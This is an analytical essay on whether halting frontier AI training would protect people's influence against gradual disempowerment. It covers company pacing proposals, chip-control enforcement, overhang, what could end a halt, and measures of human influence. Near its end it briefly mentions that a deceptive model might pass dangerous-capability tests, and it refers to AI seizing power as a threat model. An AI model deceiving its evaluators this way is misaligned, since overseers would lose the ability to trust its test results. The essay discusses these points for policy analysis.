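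OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closest to the argument from gradual disempowerment. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that superintelligence should be limited in how capable it becomes relative to people because AI should "maximize human empowerment". Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. But limits on how far AI may exceed people would come into force long after it could do most people's jobs, so claims handlers could lose their jobs and ministries could stop needing officials before any company reached the first limit.

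The companies have also not settled what to measure. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He called perplexity an excellent research tool but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well.

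Kaplan's stated concern is AI that improves itself without human oversight. But anyone worried about gradual disempowerment also has reason to care about the skills that perplexity doesn't measure. Models learn to write working code and to be useful assistants through reinforcement learning, so a company that obeyed a limit on perplexity might put its effort into the training that makes AI good at replacing staff.

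An older statement, from October 2025, fits the gradual disempowerment thesis better than most of these. In it, public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, and The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) lists mass unemployment, lost freedom and the erosion of human control among the risks they cited. The ban would still let companies train models better than today's, as long as they stopped short of superintelligence.

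People who support a halt because of gradual disempowerment now have influential allies who want to slow training, but mostly for a different reason. The difference could matter when a slowdown ended. If auditors found that the next model did what its makers intended, Amodei would lose most of his case for holding it back, even though an employer could still use it to replace half its office staff.

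### Could workers force a halt?

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, suggest a source of political pressure more closely tied to people's livelihoods. They want a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research, chiefly to prevent extinction, and they doubt that warnings about safety will win one. They object to an earlier proposal to let AI accidents happen and use them to gain support, because an accident might be easy to dismiss as a glitch, might be so bad that a ban would come too late, or might never happen. They argue that mass unemployment would be harder to explain away. Unions already know how to organise, and small business owners who feared ruin might join them.

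The plan depends on AI replacing workers suddenly, because the more slowly they lose their jobs, the less likely they are to unite in opposition. If the change were gradual, some would find other work, governments could buy off the rest with small concessions, and many would blame themselves for not learning new skills. This weakens the hope that gradual disempowerment will provoke its own remedy.

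This reasoning leads Sterri and Skjelbred to suggest that in the short run it might make sense to speed up automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections and a basic income, so that workers feel the pain. One group of campaigners would hasten the job losses while another organised the people who had lost their jobs. The two authors concede that causing serious harm in this way is ethically dubious, that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, and that the plan might defeat itself if it became public.

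Workers can force a government to act because employers need them, and every job that AI takes reduces that need. Speeding up automation to make people angry would also reduce their power to act on that anger. Workers might lose this power before they lose their jobs, because it starts to shrink once AI is able to replace them. If an AI system can do clerks' work, an employer who hasn't yet adopted it can do so when they walk out, so a strike may only speed up the change.

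If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, office workers may be able to strike effectively for little more than a year. By Krueger's guesses, they would have until about 2030 and electricians until about 2034. By Erdil's median forecast, some workers would have until about 2040. Votes would remain effective for longer than strikes, though Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to count for less once a government no longer needs the voters' work.

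Unions also might not ask for a halt. American screenwriters demanded rules on how studios used AI, which is a limit on delegation. A ban on training better models wouldn't help a clerk whose job an existing model can do. Sterri and Skjelbred counter that a ban on deployment would be a temporary victory, because investors would keep funding research, the unused models would become increasingly tempting, and their sudden release would put many more people out of work at once.

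The workers with the most useful leverage may be those who build and maintain data centres, because every large training run depends on wiring and other work that AI can't yet do. If electricians and construction workers refused to work on new data centres, they would be acting where AI development is easiest to stop. According to *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, opposition to more data centres is also one of the few things on which the American left and right agree. But these workers are among the people who gain most from the building boom, and the claims staff who have most to fear from it don't have the same leverage.

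## Could a halt itself weaken people's influence?

If electricians or voters did force a halt, officials would have to run it, and their new powers might reduce people's influence by more than the halt preserved. The fourth premise is that this would not happen. Slower growth and later medicines are real drawbacks of a halt, but they should be weighed separately, because a cancer drug that arrives five years late may lead to more deaths without making anybody's vote or strike count for less.

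*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives a balanced account of how restraint can backfire. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI development, mainly because researchers may need more time to keep AI systems under control. But he warns against assuming that a slowdown helps equally with other dangers. He notes that waiting rarely makes technical research go backwards, but it can easily allow power to become more concentrated.

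### Who would control the chips?

Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose raised the problem of enforcement in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI. Barnett pointed out that training keeps getting cheaper and that a country that broke a ban could become enormously rich. He tentatively concluded that sustaining a ban for more than a few decades might require a global police state. Belrose thought a world government strong enough to enforce a pause would make permanent tyranny more likely.

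A later essay, *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, argues that whoever controlled the world's supply of computing power would be very powerful, both because the controls would have to be severe and because computing power matters so much. According to the essay, this creates a substantial risk of a permanently authoritarian society, especially if governments set up such controls while democracy is already declining.

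Supporters of a halt reply that controlling chips intrudes on people far less than policing how they use AI. An inspector can count the processors in a data centre without learning what anybody typed into a chatbot. This reply addresses concerns about privacy well, but it is weaker on concerns about power, because an authority that decided who could buy chips could punish an opposition newspaper without reading its correspondence.

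The reply also gets weaker the longer a halt lasts. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. Suppose that training a model better than today's best takes 100,000 chips. At that rate, it would take about 1,600 chips after four years and 200 after six. Inspectors who began with a few dozen enormous sites would end up having to check places as small as university basements. If research went at half the speed because most researchers obeyed the ban, training would still take about 4,400 chips after six years, and that many chips would be much easier to find.

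Governments could try to stop the research as well. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* supports a pause on relevant algorithmic improvements but accepts that this would be harder to enforce than limits on hardware, which is easier to trace than software. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody was doing such research would require surveillance "much scarier" than chip controls. He guesses that a large coalition of countries could rely on chip controls for at least a few years, perhaps a fair bit longer, but he doubts the controls would work for decades.

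Supporters of a halt have another answer, based on the gradual disempowerment thesis. If the halt came before AI could replace soldiers and officials, an oppressive inspectorate would still need people to carry out its orders, and those people could refuse. This might not reassure the inspectorate's victims much, but they would have more leverage than people living under an automated police force.

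That answer fails if, as Duvenaud fears, a government exempts its own AI projects from the halt and keeps building the systems that would let it stop relying on its citizens.

Within one country, there is a fairly good way to keep a halt from weakening people's influence. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and Carlsmith argues that an AI regulator could likewise approve or forbid training without controlling the resulting models. He thinks this would be much harder between rival countries, because there is no neutral body they would trust with their most valuable secrets. He worries most about arrangements that put all development into one project, or that rely on one country using military supremacy to restrain the rest.

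PauseAI does not propose putting all development in a single organisation, and warns that this would create a single point of failure. But it leaves open whether doing so would be good, and wants countries to discuss this together once a pause is in place. Carlsmith's suggested safeguards include dividing oversight between several independent bodies, requiring them to be transparent, and giving their powers an expiry date. A halt with no set end could outlast those powers, but legislatures could vote every few years on whether to renew them.

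### Would a pause end with a jump?

Belrose also worried about overhang, the unused potential that builds up during a pause. If the pause did not cover hardware, she argued, chip performance per dollar would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. AI systems would become at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Developers could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended. PauseAI quotes these figures and calls the concern serious, though it says there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely.

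Belrose mainly feared that a jump would leave researchers too little time to correct a dangerous system. A jump could also leave unions, schools and tax authorities too little time to adapt, even if they could have coped with steady progress.

The invented figures from earlier roughly illustrate the effect. D is the share of tasks and decisions that people have handed over to AI, and C is the ceiling on D. In the case with a jump, C stays at 40% for five years and then jumps to 80%, the level it would have reached without the pause. In the last column, nothing builds up during the pause, and C resumes its old growth from 40%.

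| Time from the start | D with no pause | D with a five-year pause and a jump | D with a five-year pause and no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 43% | 30% | 30% |
| 6 years | 51% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 years | 58% | 50% | 35% |
| 10 years | 78% | 74% | 50% |

D rises by 10 points in the year after the jump, compared with about 7 points in the same year without a pause. The pause therefore makes the later change faster, which hurts a union that needs time to negotiate. But people have still handed over less at every date in the table. The jump cancels most of the pause's benefit, but a pause followed by a jump leaves people worse off than no pause only if the speed of change does more harm than the delay does good.

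PauseAI's remedy is to pause relevant hardware improvements too, and to keep the pause in place until developers know how to build safe AI. Stopping hardware progress would also slow the fall in the price of using existing models, so employers would have less reason to hand over more work to AI during the pause. But many of the same improvements go into computers that have nothing to do with frontier AI, so governments would need power over a much larger industry, which adds to the worry about enforcement.

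Carlsmith prefers a series of decisions about whether each new level of AI is safe enough to build. This would let progress resume in steps, giving institutions some time to adjust to each one. It would also require the regulator to keep operating, and it would work badly if developers could stockpile improvements and use them all as soon as they got permission.

### Would a halt protect the leading companies?

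A halt could leave the companies that already have the best models in charge of them for as long as it lasted. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made a version of this objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), before the debate between Barnett, Belrose and their opponents. He argued that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably concentrate power in unsustainable ways.

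This year's proposals to slow AI development have revived the argument. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' concern that a slowdown could strengthen the leading companies just as many others are trying to catch up. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes these companies' concern about safety is sincere, but points out that slower progress would also solve several business problems that rapid improvement has caused them.

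There is some evidence for this in what leading developers say. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was proposing a slowdown, not a halt, but everyone else has reason to be suspicious of a plan that is supposed to leave the leaders' advantage intact. Karpf noted that Anthropic was talking up a potential market of $30 trillion when Amodei made the proposal.

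The companies' plans to coordinate have also raised antitrust objections. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Both objections are to companies making the rules among themselves, and the companies would not need to agree on a limit if a legislature set it.

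Whether a halt would freeze the leading company's advantage depends on what the law forbids. Suppose the best model can do 40% of tasks and a competitor's can do 35%. A law that required both companies to stop training would keep the competitor behind. A halt as defined here would forbid only models more capable than the best existing one, so the competitor could still catch up. Customers might then be able to switch between the two easily. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Thompson that Microsoft's software would let customers use models from several companies as well as open-weight ones.

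Catching up would still take chips, and companies with the most data centres could run many more copies of the same model. A country that had no advanced chips when a halt began might remain dependent on foreign AI. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar problem, since it recognised five nuclear powers and required its other members to forgo nuclear weapons. Governments could reduce the inequality by guaranteeing other countries access to computing power, though that would make it harder to monitor how it was used.

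More competition between AI companies would also have mixed effects on most people's influence. It would stop one supplier from controlling every ministry's software, but it would make AI cheaper for employers who want to replace their staff. The insurer's claims handlers who lost their jobs to AI would be little better off if ten companies sold such systems instead of one.

### What if people need better AI?

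Perhaps the best argument against a halt is that ordinary people could use better AI to defend their influence. A tenants' association could use it to check a landlord's accounts, and a parliamentary committee could use it to find the clause that mattered most in a thousand-page bill. Better AI might also help countries negotiate, or let inspectors check compliance with an agreement without seeing the other side's secrets. If AI improved people's ability to bargain and oversee faster than it reduced the need for their work, a halt would leave them with less influence than they would otherwise have had.

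Ralston (2026) gives a partial answer in *Stop!*, arguing that people are only beginning to benefit from existing models and could keep spreading those benefits during a halt. A tenants' association may need a subscription and somebody with a free evening more than it needs a better model. A parliament could give its committees the same AI that ministers use, without waiting for the next version.

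Ralston also thinks developers could keep improving specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This would preserve some medical benefits, but it is a poor way to preserve people's influence. Self-driving lorries are specialised systems too, and they would remove the leverage that the Canadian protesters had. AlphaFold threatens people's influence much less, so governments would have to consider which human jobs a specialised system would replace.

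Better AI would also help the landlords and officials whom people are trying to influence. A landlord could use it to prepare more convincing accounts, and a minister could use it to write a bill that a parliamentary committee's AI had trouble with. The effect on people's influence depends on who gains more. Organisations with money and private data will often be able to make better use of a new model than a tenants' association can, though the association may gain more if it has never been able to afford an accountant.

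A halt would therefore deprive people of some useful tools, and nobody knows how valuable those tools would have been. The loss would be greatest if the next generation of models were unusually good at helping people work together but not much better than current models at doing people's jobs. That seems unlikely, because many of the skills AI needs to advise a committee well would also help it replace the committee's staff.

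### Could development start again?

A halt could last much longer than its supporters intended if it scared investors away. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress is driven by the long-term improvement of chips and the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum, which would be difficult to regain once lost. The essay concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a period when money and interest dry up, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate risk of extinction.

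The prediction about investors is plausible. Companies are building data centres because they expect better models to earn a lot of money, and a halt with no end date would make those data centres a much worse investment. Even a short pause could make lenders worry about another one.

But the loss of investment might not be permanent. At Belrose's rate of hardware improvement, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million after ten years, even with no new ideas about training. Investors would be very unlikely to ignore that saving if the law allowed them to resume. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that people would fail to restart for an extremely long time. Grace compares this fear to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again.

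The fear of a permanent stop is also hard to combine with the fear of an overhang. If money and skilled researchers had left the field, developers could not quickly make full use of better chips. Either outcome is possible, but a critic should not count both at full strength against the same halt. PauseAI's plan to stop hardware progress would make a sudden jump in capabilities less likely and a slow restart more likely.

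The collapse of investment would do surprisingly little damage to people's influence. If AI development never resumed, people would lose whatever good a future superintelligence might have done them, but employers and governments would still need many of them. The crash could still weaken workers' bargaining position, because they have trouble demanding better terms in a recession. Bankrupt companies might also sell their chips cheaply to governments or to businesses that wanted to run existing models. A government that bought the whole industry would come close to what Duvenaud fears.

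### What if only some developers stop?

The argument that a halt would hand power to somebody worse applies mainly when one company or country stops alone. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that if the leading companies paused, trailing companies would catch up and take more risks. Decker thinks the leading companies need an advantage to be able to take the costly precautions that make AI safer. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the sponsorship did not affect these views.

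A company that stops alone would also do little for the insurer's employees, who could lose their jobs to a rival developer's model. The danger is greater at the level of countries. Carlsmith worries that democracies could give up a lead to authoritarian states, which might use AI to gain lasting military and economic dominance. Democracies could lose that lead if they alone restricted AI, or if an international agreement gave other countries enough time or secret information to catch up.

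The essayist Scott Alexander opposes a strategy of stopping alone and raising awareness. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause. Alexander's objection is therefore not an argument against all halts.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop its frontier training alone and resume if this fails to persuade others to stop. That limits how far the company could fall behind. A voluntary stop also avoids most of the danger of giving governments new powers, since nobody has to inspect or punish the other companies. But Irving would move researchers to alignment and product work. Better products would speed up the use of existing models, which someone worried about gradual disempowerment would want to avoid.

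Any effective halt on the whole industry requires someone with the power to enforce it and deprives people of AI that might have helped them. A long halt also risks a collapse in investment, but that threatens future benefits far more than people's present influence. Large overhangs and frozen leads result mainly from poor design, and governments can reduce them by including hardware in the halt, restarting development in steps and applying the same capability limit to everyone, including their own laboratories. The objection that a halt could give authoritarian states the lead is strongest when those states have not joined it, or have joined without effective inspection.

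A halt of a few years that bound both governments and their rivals could plausibly preserve more of people's influence than it took away, though by the earlier calculation it would mostly delay the loss. A halt of several decades could protect much more, but only if people were willing to give inspectors power over smaller and smaller groups of chips, and could trust the inspectors not to abuse it.

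## What would a halt be used for, and when could it end?

The fifth premise is that supporters of a halt can explain what it is for and what would end it. People would be more willing to live with decades of inspections if they knew this.

In *What happens after we stop AI* (2026), Krueger doesn't think anyone has to decide beforehand what a halt would be used for or when it could end. He compares AI to a house fire, which the owner puts out before deciding whether to turn the burner back on. A commenter replied that stopping without a plan would be bad policy because so many people already use AI and have invested so much money in it.

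The comparison works well for a takeover if a takeover would require models that don't exist yet, but less well for gradual disempowerment. Krueger's second step is to check that nothing is still smouldering, but if a halt covered only training, employers and ministries would still be handing work to the models they had.

### Why a safety test would not be enough

Someone who wants a halt because AI might seize power can say roughly when it should end. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers stop certain work whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume once they have adequate safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would keep a halt in place until development can proceed without the risk of extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse.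 Tests for dangerous capabilities are hard to design, and a deceptive model might pass them, but the testers at least have a model to examine.

Kulveit and colleagues locate the problem in institutions, so a perfectly obedient model could pass every test and still replace the officials a government used to need. A halt that ends once alignment is solved could therefore leave the problem in place. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its writers recommend as a plan, includes such a halt as part of a US and Chinese effort to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, explained to Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), countries stop in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms the best human experts, and stay there until researchers have solved alignment, indefinitely if necessary.

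By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have jobs, and the rest live very comfortably on a citizens' dividend. Kokotajlo warns that governments have less incentive to care about citizens who need support but produce nothing. The plan spreads AI among many companies and countries, partly to keep a few people from ruling everyone else. But much of the gradual disempowerment would already have happened during the pause, and proving the next model safe would not reverse it.

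According to Longterm Wiki, PauseAI wants a pause to last until developers can guarantee safety and there is democratic control. The second condition is closer to what the gradual disempowerment thesis requires, but somebody still has to decide what counts as democratic control.

### What could people do with the time?

Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for individuals, institutions that keep serving people whose work they don't need, and research on aligning whole societies with their members. Raymond Douglas, a co-author, listed projects of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025). He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours.

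Changing how a country governs itself takes far longer. In 1986 a royal commission recommended that New Zealand adopt a form of proportional representation. Voters first used it in 1996, after two referendums. A three-year pause starting in 1986 would have ended before the first of these. New Zealand could also look to West Germany, which had used a similar system for decades, whereas nobody has yet designed the democratic processes that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

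Krueger cares more about using a pause for social reform than for technical research. He wants the collective interest, rather than competition, to determine how fast AI develops. He also suggests a new bill of rights, which would let people appeal important decisions to a human and avoid manipulative technology. A right of appeal would help the insurer's customers, and the insurer would have to keep some staff to hear appeals. But a legislature could pass most of these rights without a halt. The EU, for example, gave people some protection against solely automated decisions while developers kept training models.

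AI delegates have caused more disagreement. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he thinks they would mostly solve the problem if everybody had a loyal and competitive one early enough. (The "intelligence curse" is Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's name for a related danger, that the powerful will stop investing in people once AI does the work.) A delegate could invest its owner's savings and warn her when voters were about to lose control of their government. Greenblatt would also require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models, so that customers could choose a version loyal to them and not to the company. He gives lower priority to redistribution and to research on aligning whole societies, which he thinks the delegates could do. He wrote this in about an hour and a half, and doubts that the threat would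 disempower all of humanity.

Kulveit replied a few days later in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He supports building delegates, but points out that governments and companies would have them too, and could afford better ones. A woman who sues a large company today may face excellent lawyers, but they are human and she might outwit them. Her cheap AI would have much less chance against the company's expensive one. The company's AI systems would also work together easily because they share a goal, while millions of personal delegates would have different goals. Kulveit concludes that people would still need a state committed to empowering them.

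A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that while AI is fairly weak, a corporate legal department will get more out of it than ordinary people can. Once AI is so good that the user's skill no longer matters, the commenter added, it can also do ordinary people's jobs, and an AI delegate acting for them has nothing left to bargain with. Someone else replied that powerful parties, companies and officials compete with one another, and some of them would want to change the rules in ways that helped ordinary people.

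A halt that covered companies' internal models would help people's AI delegates, because a company could no longer use a model a generation ahead of its customer's, though it could still afford to run far more copies. But the halt would also keep delegates at roughly today's quality, which may be too low to protect anybody.

Research on institutions is better suited to a halt. Douglas suggests studying Norway, which grew rich from oil without becoming a rentier state. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, so one plausible lesson is to build strong institutions before the money arrives. This lesson is a decent argument for gaining time while governments still need taxpayers. But Norway has always needed its workers, so its institutions have never been tested without that need.

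Douglas is least hopeful about research on whole societies. He argues that giving individuals more power isn't enough, because institutions also shape what individuals want. He would like a theory precise enough to explain, for example, why the US Constitution doesn't lead to centralised power. His best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned early forms of AGI to develop such a theory, though he thinks it can't hurt to try sooner. If he is right, a halt would prevent people from building the AI they need to finish this research.

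Some of this work lacks money more than time. Kulveit's research group had begun experiments in which AI systems of different strengths negotiated with one another. The results should matter to anyone relying on AI delegates, but the group had to scale the experiments down almost to nothing for lack of funding. A government could pay for such experiments now, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a halt.

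### Could a measure of influence end the halt?

A halt could end when people's influence was secure, if anyone could measure that. Kulveit and colleagues propose several metrics, and a government could turn each into a condition for resuming training. For instance, it could require AI's share of GDP to stay below 10% for five years.

| Possible condition | Data that exist now | How somebody could game it |
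|---|---|---|
| AI earns a small, stable share of GDP | No direct figure, since national accounts divide income between labour and capital | Record AI's earnings as ordinary software or consulting |
| People make most major corporate decisions | Surveys of which firms use AI, but not of who decides | Have a director sign whatever the AI recommends |
| AI spends little money unsupervised | No official series, though banks could collect one | Have a person approve one large budget a year |
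| People make most widely consumed content | Rough estimates from AI detectors and streaming services | Edit AI text lightly and put a person's name on it |
| Laws stay simple enough to understand | Plenty, because laws are public | Pass short laws and put the details in regulations or software |

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, already gathers indicators for the economy, culture and other parts of society. But AI's share of GDP could mislead even if nobody manipulated it. If AI did twice as much work at a fifth of the price, spending on it would fall by 60%. Legal complexity has the best data, but it may be the indicator least connected to the problem. Laws were hard to read long before AI, and Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to automate decisions that officials had made.

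The measure of corporate decisions looks easiest to improve. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending human overseers cases they should reject, to see whether they do. An inspector might slip 20 bad recommendations a year into an insurer's board papers. If the board approved 15 of them, it would clearly be exercising little judgment of its own.

This test is much harder to fake than a signature, but the board could use a second AI to find the planted cases. A commenter also warned that such tests mainly catch the failures that testers expect. The tests could miss an office where people notice a problem but do nothing because they fear liability.

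RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* offers a more abstract measure, based on groups whose members can settle a matter if they all agree. Researchers would test whether an AI system reduces the number of people in these groups or controls which options reach them. In the model, the erosion ends when a single group, as small as possible, decides everything. A regulator could estimate how close a parliament or a company board is to that point because both hold votes, but it is hard to see how anyone could make the same estimate for a country's music.

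Douglas also worries that when a measure becomes a target, people improve the figure instead of what it was meant to represent. Governments would choose the measures, and may gain if citizens have less influence.

Even accurate figures would only measure how much influence people had during the halt. If people still made 60% of decisions after ten years, the reason might be that no available model could make them, and that share could fall once the halt ended and more capable models were built. To decide when to end the halt, governments need to know whether their institutions would withstand models that nobody has trained yet.

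The nearest thing to a test would be to take a small step forward and then wait a long time. In the earlier arithmetic, about half of a better model's effect would appear within three years, and nearly 80% within seven. A regulator who wanted to see most of the effect before allowing the next step would therefore permit one step about every seven years. The regulator would also need a way to undo a step that went badly, which would be difficult once the insurer's experienced staff had retired.

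A public vote would be a simpler condition for ending a halt. Krueger wants everyone to have a say in what follows a halt, and the public statement of October 2025 made strong public support one of its conditions for building superintelligence. A referendum would show whether people had agreed to resume development. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't show whether they would still have any influence twenty years later. Kulveit complains that economic remedies usually ignore where people's preferences come from, and voters who had spent the halt talking to AI companions might have picked up some of their preferences from them.

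### Do institutions reform without pressure?

A halt might delay reform by making it less urgent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can respond to a gradual problem far more effectively once it has begun. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* suggests that fear of unemployment could make AI a major political issue.

History gives this some support. The United States created Social Security in 1935, during the Great Depression. Britain published its plan for a welfare state in 1942, during the Second World War, and opened the National Health Service six years later. But both governments needed their citizens to work, and Britain also needed them to fight. Public pressure works best on governments that depend on the public, so waiting for that pressure to grow is risky if AI is reducing that dependence.

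A halt on training wouldn't remove all the pressure for reform. In the invented example, the share of tasks and decisions that people have handed over to AI rises from 10% to 30% during the first five years of a halt. Many clerks would lose their jobs in that time, and they would have good reason to demand reform while employers still needed most other workers. This is one of the better arguments for halting early. It depends on existing models continuing to spread, and that spread is usually the main objection to a halt.

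### Would a steady slowdown work better?

A slowdown doesn't need a condition for ending, because development never stops. Schools and tax authorities could adjust to each change as it came, and a student choosing a degree would have a better idea of what jobs would exist when she finished. A halt, however, is easier to define and probably easier to check.

The table below compares the two policies, using the same invented numbers as before. One country pauses for five years and then returns to the old rate of progress. The other lets the capability ceiling rise at half the old rate throughout. In both countries, AI could handle 80% of tasks and decisions after ten years. The figures show how much people have actually handed over.

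| Time from the start | Five-year pause, then the old rate | Half the old rate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30% | 37% |
| 10 years | 50% | 59% |
| 15 years | 80% | 80% |

The pause leaves people with more influence for most of the period, but they then lose it faster. Between years 10 and 15, the handover grows by 30 points after the pause and by 21 under the slowdown. The pause is better if a government will use the first five years to pass reforms. If it is likely to delay them until year six, the slowdown gives it longer to react.

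Many supporters of slowing down want something much milder than either. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed the petition that AI company employees published in July. Ball says most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. That might prevent a sudden explosion in AI's abilities, but it would give a parliament or a tax office less time to adapt than it has now.

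Current proposals for a speed limit also measure the wrong thing for addressing gradual disempowerment. AI Futures Project suggests tracking models with a general index of capability, including some private tests that are harder to game. It also suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A government worried about gradual disempowerment could instead tie the permitted speed to how well its own institutions work, and tighten the limit whenever too many ministries approved errors planted to test them. A faulty measure would then make progress somewhat too fast or too slow, whereas a faulty condition for ending a halt could let all the halted development resume at once.

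### Who accepts a permanent ban?

If nobody can state a workable condition for ending a halt, the argument from gradual disempowerment supports a permanent ban, which few people say they want. In *Stop AI*, Krueger says that by stopping he means an indefinite global pause, which leaves open whether development ever resumes. One reader thought this more coherent than a temporary pause, and accused people who campaign for pauses of softening their real position to please the public. The reader still considered a stop untenable, because it seemed to require dismantling the whole supply chain for computing hardware.

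*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) comes closer. It proposes closing "the gates to AGI and superintelligence" and building other things instead, which could continue for as long as people liked it. Douglas doesn't endorse a permanent ban, but thinks people should at least consider that the best future may be one in which nobody ever builds AGI. A ban could also become permanent without anyone planning it. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, written for the 2023 debate, Barnett saw a considerable chance that society would impose an indefinite ban in practice.

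Countries have agreed to permanent bans before, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, although the Soviet Union secretly violated it on an enormous scale. But biological weapons, unlike AI, can't be used to run a business. When a reader asked why Greenblatt's post had ignored Aguirre's approach, another commenter replied that enforcement was not the main difficulty, because states can use force but first need a reason to agree. The commenter thought AI would probably have to help them find one.

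A ban on AGI would at least be narrower than a halt on everything better than today's models. Developers could keep improving systems that help people with their work, which Douglas would like more of. Sceptics replied that companies will always prefer AI that replaces people. One comment on Douglas's list argued that automating 90% of tasks captures almost none of the value, because unusual cases still require a person. That is probably an exaggeration, but the need for people in those cases would also preserve workers' bargaining power. A permanent ban would have to prevent companies from ever automating the part of the work they would pay most to automate.
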